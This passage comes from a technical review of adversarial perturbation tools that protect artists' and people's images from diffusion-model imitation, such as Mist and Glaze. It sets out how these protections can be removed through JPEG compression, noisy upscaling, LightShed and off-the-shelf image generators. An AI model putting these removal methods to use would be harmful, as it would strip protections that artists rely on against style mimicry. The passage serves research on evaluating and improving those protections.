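The appendix has a worse result. When the adversary compresses the photographs at JPEG quality 30 and then prompts for "a dslr portrait of sks person", the failure rate is 0.20, the identity match 0.47 and BRISQUE 8.7. Without protection, the same prompt gives 0.21, 0.48 and 9.6. Ordinary compression and a reworded prompt therefore remove the protection on every measure, including image quality. Van Le and colleagues concede that their tests may not cover every way to erase the protection. Liu and colleagues retested ASPL with blurring and cropping and also found it fragile.

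### Mist: two losses at once

Liang and Wu, who had also worked on AdvDM, objected that existing protections each suited only one kind of misuse. PhotoGuard, for example, worked against editing but failed against textual inversion. With Mist, they wanted one perturbation that would work against textual inversion, DreamBooth and editing.

Mist's solution is to add an encoder loss to AdvDM's denoiser loss. It searches for the perturbation that maximizes the denoiser's error, multiplied by a weight $w$, minus the distance between the picture's code and a target picture's code. (The signs in the paper's equations are inconsistent, but this is the aim.) A larger $w$ puts more emphasis on the denoiser. PGD runs for 100 steps of 1/255, within a budget of 17/255, about twice AdvDM's.

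Users can choose among three modes. The *semantic* mode uses only the denoiser loss, the *textural* mode uses only the encoder loss, and the *fused* mode, the default, uses both with $w=10^4$.

Mist's target image is a dense, high-contrast pattern of repeated "MIST" logos. Liang and Wu compared it with three other targets, using the textural mode against DreamBooth. A plain black picture did worst, which suggests that PhotoGuard's plain gray would also be a poor choice here. A photograph of a building did best at first, with an FID of 498 against 393 for the logos. After the adversary cropped and resized the protected pictures, the logos had the highest FID, though a photograph of a sculpture did better on precision. With one test per target, the logo pattern looks like a reasonable choice but not clearly the best.

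Precision here is roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the originals, so a lower value means better protection. For the main comparison, Liang and Wu trained on Van Gogh's paintings and generated 50 pictures per condition. To test robustness, they cut 64 pixels from every side of the training pictures and enlarged the rest to the original size.

| Misuse | Mode | FID | Precision | FID after cropping | Precision after cropping |
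|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | No protection | 237.6 | 0.90 | 280.6 | 1.00 |
| | Textural | 419.4 | 0.04 | 303.1 | 0.72 |
| | Semantic | 465.8 | 0.02 | 350.9 | 0.18 |
| | Fused (default) | 371.1 | 0.22 | 277.9 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth | No protection | 274.4 | 0.88 | 279.5 | 0.88 |
| | Textural | 392.9 | 0.26 | 353.9 | 0.58 |
| | Semantic | 376.2 | 0.38 | 267.3 | 0.96 |
| | Fused (default) | 444.9 | 0.10 | 340.2 | 0.72 |

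The default mode protects against both DreamBooth and textual inversion, as intended. Against DreamBooth, it works better than either loss alone until the adversary crops the pictures, after which the textural mode works better. Against textual inversion, it works worse than either loss alone before cropping. After cropping, its FID is slightly lower than that of unprotected pictures, although its precision still shows some effect.

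The results also don't change smoothly with $w$. Against DreamBooth, precision is 0.04 at $w=10^3$ and 0.26 at $w=10^5$, so the default isn't the best setting on that measure. Liang and Wu suspect that the two losses partly interfere with each other. Chance could also explain some of the variation, since the test used one painter and 50 pictures per condition. For editing, the paper includes only example pictures, made with the commercial service NovelAI.

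Mist's user documentation, *Modes and Parameters*, recommends the semantic mode mainly against textual inversion and DreamBooth, but the table on the same page rates that mode "weak" against DreamBooth, the fused mode "medium" and the textural mode "strong". The table fits the cropped results better than the recommendation does.

### How much of the work the encoder does

Liang and Wu say the textural mode is strong against DreamBooth partly because fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged. An encoder loss therefore mostly avoids the two-level problem, since the defender already has the encoder that the adversary will use.

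Much of the denoiser loss's effect may also come from the encoder. The picture passes through the encoder before the loss is computed, so a perturbation can raise the loss just by distorting the code. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* that this is what happens. In AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, they found that the code could change ten times as much as the picture, once both were put on the same scale. Decoding the changed code directly, without any denoising, produced flaws similar to those in the edited pictures. They then perturbed the code itself, with nearly ten times the usual budget, and the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well.

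Perturbations that *lower* the denoiser's loss also protected pictures, by making the edits blurry. This is difficult to explain if the protection comes from a high loss.

AdvDM's original results are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues also tried simply pushing a picture's code as far as possible from its starting point. Against textual inversion, this gave an FID of 175, compared with 186 for AdvDM and 55 for no protection, and its precision was slightly better than AdvDM's. They preferred AdvDM because its example pictures showed more damage to shapes and colours.

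Xue and colleagues tested editing and textual inversion, which leave the denoiser's weights fixed, so their results may not hold for DreamBooth, which changes them. The best evidence on DreamBooth comes from *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026), which compared protections at equal budgets. Mist did no better than an encoder loss alone, and both beat Anti-DreamBooth.

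### Does Mist outlast Glaze?

Liang and Wu tried random noise, Glaze and Mist, and say that only Mist still worked after cropping and resizing. Their evidence is a single set of example pictures based on Van Gogh's paintings, with no scores for Glaze and no ratings by artists.

The perturbation limits were also unequal. Mist could change each colour value by up to 17/255, while Glaze, at very high intensity but only medium render quality, could change it by up to 20/255. Because Glaze controls visible change through LPIPS, its higher per-pixel maximum is a poor measure of how strong its perturbation was overall. A fair test would have matched the two tools on visibility.

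Mist also tends to cover the generated picture with visible patterns, which anyone can spot in an example. Glaze is meant to make the generator produce a picture in the wrong style, which can look clean, so judging whether it worked takes someone who knows the style. Van Gogh is an awkward test case too, because Stable Diffusion can probably imitate him without any new training pictures.

"Still worked" seems generous given Mist's own scores. After cropping, the default mode's precision against DreamBooth was 0.72, not far from the 0.88 for unprotected paintings. Glaze may well have done worse in this test, but a few pictures of one painter's work aren't enough to show that Mist is more durable.

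## Attempts to remove the protections, 2023 to 2026

Cropping, blurring and compression weaken a perturbation but also damage the picture. *Purification* methods try to remove the perturbation and keep the picture intact. They use a model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. Because a protected picture is an ordinary picture plus a pattern that ordinary pictures don't contain, the model can change it to look more like an ordinary one.

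DiffPure, a common removal method, works much like SDEdit. It adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The model is unlikely to recreate the perturbation, but it must also estimate any real detail that the noise covered. Removing more of the perturbation requires more noise, so more of the original picture is lost. Better generators estimate the missing detail more accurately, so progress in image generation also helps people remove protections.

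The first published attempt, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023), appeared in April 2023, two months after PhotoGuard. It applied JPEG compression to photographs protected with either PhotoGuard method. Without compression, adding heavy rain to a protected photograph of a dog changed the dog and merged its paw into something like foam. After moderate compression, the edit looked much like one made from the unprotected photograph. Gaussian blur, rotation and flipping did not have this effect, so the perturbation is probably not just fine detail that any softening would remove.

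The evidence that compression can defeat PhotoGuard is a handful of example pictures, with no scores. Still, saving a screenshot can compress a picture in the same way, so an adversary might defeat PhotoGuard by accident. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that the Glaze paper tested only very heavy compression, which can ruin an imitation whether or not the original picture was protected with Glaze.

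Permanent protection also seems unlikely for a more general reason. If a person can recognize what is in a protected picture, the information must still be there, and human vision shows that some process can recover it. An adversary would still have to work out how to build such a process.

### The dispute over IMPRESS

Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, the first purification method designed for style protections, in October 2023. It uses a side effect of misleading the encoder. If Stable Diffusion encodes an ordinary picture and immediately decodes it, the result looks almost the same. A Glazed picture changes more. IMPRESS therefore looks for a second small change, $\delta_{pur}$, that lets the Glazed picture $x_g$ survive this round trip:

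$$\min_{\delta_{pur}}\ \|(x_g+\delta_{pur})-\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_g+\delta_{pur}))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_g+\delta_{pur},\,x_g)<p$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder and $p$ limits the visible change. The formula omits the original artwork because the adversary doesn't have it. IMPRESS assumes that a picture that changes little when encoded and decoded will have roughly the code it had before protection, but nothing guarantees this.

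Two months later, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code themselves and disputed the results in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. The original tests had concentrated on Monet and Van Gogh, whom Stable Diffusion can imitate anyway. Imitations of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, still had many flaws after purification. So did imitations of the smooth-surfaced work of the historical painters Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky. IMPRESS also blurred unprotected pictures.

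The Glaze team also objected to scoring imitations with CLIP, which its own paper had done too. CLIP still classifies a very bad cubist painting as cubist, so a purification method that badly damages the picture can get a good score. The team stopped using this measure in October 2023. The objection is sound, but the team's case against IMPRESS rests on example pictures from four artists, without any ratings.

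### Ten artists, three protections

To address these problems, Hönig, Rando and colleagues used human ratings and chose five historical and five contemporary artists. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not PhotoGuard. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

Hönig and colleagues tried four removal methods: adding random noise, DiffPure, an extended version of IMPRESS, and a new method called *noisy upscaling*. The Glaze team had already tested compressing a picture and then enlarging it with an upscaler, a model that fills in missing detail. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler made the compression flaws worse. Because the upscaler had been trained on pictures with random noise, they added random noise instead of compressing. The upscaler then removed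 both the noise and most of the perturbation.

Raters saw two imitations side by side, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, answering separately which picture had higher quality and which fitted the artist's style better. The score is the share of votes for the imitation of protected art. A score of 50% means raters had no overall preference, while a score near 0% means the protection worked very well.

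| Protection | Quality, no removal | Quality, noisy upscaling | Style, no removal | Style, noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22.2% | 39.4% | 30.8% | 41.6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 45.0% | 21.8% | 44.0% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 42.8% | 19.4% | 44.2% |

All three protections made imitations worse when nobody tried to remove them, but noisy upscaling undid most of the effect. Glaze was the weakest of the three before removal. After removal, the adversary scored lowest against Glaze, though the scores differed by only a few points.

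The Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to noisy upscaling, which did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The extended IMPRESS did worse. Against Glaze, it raised the quality score to 35.4% but lowered the style score from 30.8% to 27.8%. For Glaze at least, this fits the team's complaints better than Hönig and colleagues' view that the main idea of IMPRESS is sound.

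Quality scores varied widely between artists, which the averages don't show. After noisy upscaling of Glazed work, one contemporary artist's score was 12%, while Alphonse Mucha's was 56%. The contemporary artist's style was also hard to imitate from unprotected work, which may explain the low score better than Glaze does.

### Did removal really make no difference?

Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods produce imitations "indistinguishable" on average from those of unprotected art. This is a little too strong for noisy upscaling alone. Every score in the table is below 50%, and each is based on 500 votes, so a gap like the one for Glaze is unlikely to be chance. The gap could come from what remains of the protection or from damage that the upscaler does to any picture. Testing noisy upscaling on unprotected art would help to distinguish these causes.

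The claim depends partly on a score called *best-of-4*, which for each prompt uses whichever of the four removal methods raters liked most. The score ranges from 51% to 62%. It favors the adversary, who gets four attempts while the model trained on unprotected art gets one. If raters answered at random, picking the best of four methods afterwards would still give a score of about two thirds. A real adversary can try several methods and keep the best picture, but someone working from unprotected art can also make several pictures and keep the best.

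The raters were another point of dispute. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to help expose flaws in protective tools. The Glaze team had already argued that such raters often can't judge whether a style imitation succeeds. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people buy art, so an imitation that convinces them can hurt an artist's business. A few artists also told them that imitations of their own work had succeeded.

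Random answers from careless raters would push every score towards 50%, which counts as success for the adversary. After an early pilot produced answers barely better than chance, the researchers added checks to filter out bad answers. Carelessness can't explain the main result, because raters gave Mist's imitations only 9.0% for quality before removal. They could clearly see a difference then, and mostly stopped seeing it after noisy upscaling. Lay raters are more likely to be a problem for Glaze, which can make an imitation come out clean but in a subtly wrong style.

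The settings also favoured the adversary against Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Hönig and colleagues limited both to a per-pixel change of 8/255, whereas Mist's own paper used 17/255 and Anti-DreamBooth's default is about 13/255. The researchers ran Glaze at its highest setting and thought its changes were no more visible than those of the other two. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth might have protected images better at their usual strength, but their noise would have been more visible.

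They also tested only Mist's textural mode, which targets the encoder, because they could not get the denoiser part to work as a robust protection. Mist's default is the fused mode, so the scores don't directly measure the protection most users get. The choice was probably fair, since Mist's documentation rates the textural mode as the strongest against DreamBooth. They tested Anti-DreamBooth on styles, although it was designed to protect faces.

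### Why Glaze did worse than its authors had found

Even without removing the protection, Glaze's scores of 22.2% and 30.8% are far from the original Glaze results. An imitation of Glazed art should win a comparison only if it succeeds or the other one fails, and by the artists' original ratings that should happen only about 10% of the time.

Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard script, not designed to get around Glaze, from HuggingFace, a site for sharing AI models. The Glaze team sent them its own script, which used DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. On one contemporary artist's work, the Glaze team's script produced clearly worse imitations than the HuggingFace script, even from unprotected pictures.

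The two versions of Stable Diffusion share the encoder that Glaze targets, so the perturbation should distort the codes equally in both. Better training seems to recover more of the style from the same distorted codes. If so, Glaze's original 93.3% success rate was partly due to the adversary's poor fine-tuning. However, the comparison of scripts covers only one artist, and the use of lay raters may also explain some of the gap.

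### Glaze 2 and Mist v2

Hönig and colleagues tried Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, both released after the user study, on one artist's cartoon-like pictures. The new perturbations were more visible, and noisy upscaling still removed them well enough for a close imitation. The researchers show pictures but give no ratings. A cartoon style was a reasonable choice for testing Glaze 2.0, which was advertised as particularly improved for smooth art.

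In its response, the University of Chicago team behind Glaze confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But it argues that the upscaler replaces many of the artist's own pixels with guesses, so removing Glaze also removes some of the style. This loss is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures, while smooth styles are more vulnerable to the attack. IMPRESS showed the opposite pattern in the team's tests, so an attacker could choose a method to suit the artist.

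The Glaze team first based its claim that noisy upscaling reduces picture quality on its own version of the upscaler. After receiving the original code, the team acknowledged that it produced better pictures. The team also released Glaze 2.1, with "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling, but showed only three kinds of example pictures, too few to tell how much the update helps. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal method trained on pictures from version 2.1 and reports promising results.

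Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, gives the current version as 2.2 and lists one change in it, support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. The University of Chicago still tells artists that screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise don't break Glaze, but it also still warns that the protection may not last. It lists only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks.

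The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust these tools will publish work they would otherwise have kept private. The Glaze team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to protect their pictures again after each update. Updates can help with new pictures, but not with copies that somebody has already downloaded.

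American copyright law prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to a work. Shan and colleagues suggest that this could cover removing Glaze, though they present it as an open question. If courts agreed, artists would have grounds to sue people who removed the protection.

### LightShed learns the noise from the public tools

The Glaze team keeps its code private to make attacks harder, but Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed* using only the finished tools. They ran pictures through the tools to get protected and unprotected versions of each, then trained a network on the difference. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in Fawkes.

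According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the network suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the regular patterns of the perturbation. It then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. It also scores how likely the picture is to be protected, so an adversary can skip unprotected pictures.

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms. Nightshade, another tool from the Glaze team, is meant to make generators learn wrong meanings for words. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze. They share the code only on request and for research, and Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the aim is to help develop better protections for artists.

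### General image editors as removal tools

By 2026, an adversary no longer needed a specialized method to remove the protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with a short instruction to clean them up. They compared this with three specialized methods, each time on pictures protected with Mist.

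The first comparison was with INSIGHT, which uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to how it looks to people. The researchers cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. They then used CLIP to check whether the generated pictures looked like Van Gogh's work.

| Processing before fine-tuning | Van Gogh is CLIP's first guess | Van Gogh is in CLIP's top three | BRISQUE (lower is better) |
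|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.3% | 60.9 |
| INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% | 29.2 |
| FLUX, a general image generator | 4.1% | 74.6% | 22.7 |

FLUX beat INSIGHT on every measure. But the comparison used Van Gogh's work and CLIP, the same combination the Glaze team objected to in the IMPRESS tests. The low figures for the first guess are also hard to interpret without a score for unprotected paintings.

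The second test compared FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o with two specialized methods, noisy upscaling and LightShed, using textual inversion on photographs of cats. Online participants, 15 in one study and 6 in another, judged pairs of generated pictures. When asked how well the pictures showed a cat, they preferred GPT-4o's results to those of the specialized methods in 87% to 100% of pairs. They also preferred pictures generated from unprotected photographs to LightShed's in over 85% of pairs, and Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist.

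That conclusion is doubtful. The participants' answers showed no statistically significant difference between pictures from unprotected photographs and pictures from uncleaned Mist-protected ones. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real effect, but it doesn't establish that Mist had much effect. LightShed's poor results may therefore reflect damage that LightShed itself caused. When judging how well the pictures showed a cat, participants preferred those from photographs cleaned by GPT-4o to those from unprotected photographs in more than 80% of pairs, which suggests that GPT-4o was improving the photographs as well as removing noise.

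The same approach worked on other kinds of protection, whose effect before cleaning was clearer. UnGANable protects photographs of faces from editing with an older type of generator. None of the faces reconstructed from the protected photographs matched the right person before cleaning, but 77.8% did after cleaning with Stable Diffusion 3. SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can tell when somebody has fine-tuned a generator on them. Cleaning with FLUX cut the share of generated pictures that SIREN could trace from 100% to 1.6%. Newer and larger models generally removed protections better than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

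### Building protections that are harder to remove

The obvious way to counter removal is to include the removal method when computing the perturbation, so that only noise that survives it counts as a success. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable by cleaning the picture after every optimization step. Only 17% of the photographs then withstood cleaning. The loss stopped improving after about four steps, which suggests that the cleaning left little the optimizer could use to improve the perturbation. A similar attempt with SIREN failed completely.

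*BlurGuard* aims to make protective noise hard to recognize for anyone who hasn't seen the original. It blurs the perturbation so that it looks less like the fine grain that purification removes. VINE, an invisible watermark that also relies on broad, smooth changes, gives this idea some support, since FLUX removed it from only about 12% of pictures. But VINE's changes were concentrated near the edges, and trimming a thin strip from the border destroyed nearly all of the watermarks.

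*MIRAGE* uses a perturbation meant to make a commercial editing service refuse the request, rather than to spoil the edited picture. That could stop a casual user, but it offers little protection against somebody who runs an open model at home, because that model may not refuse requests at all.
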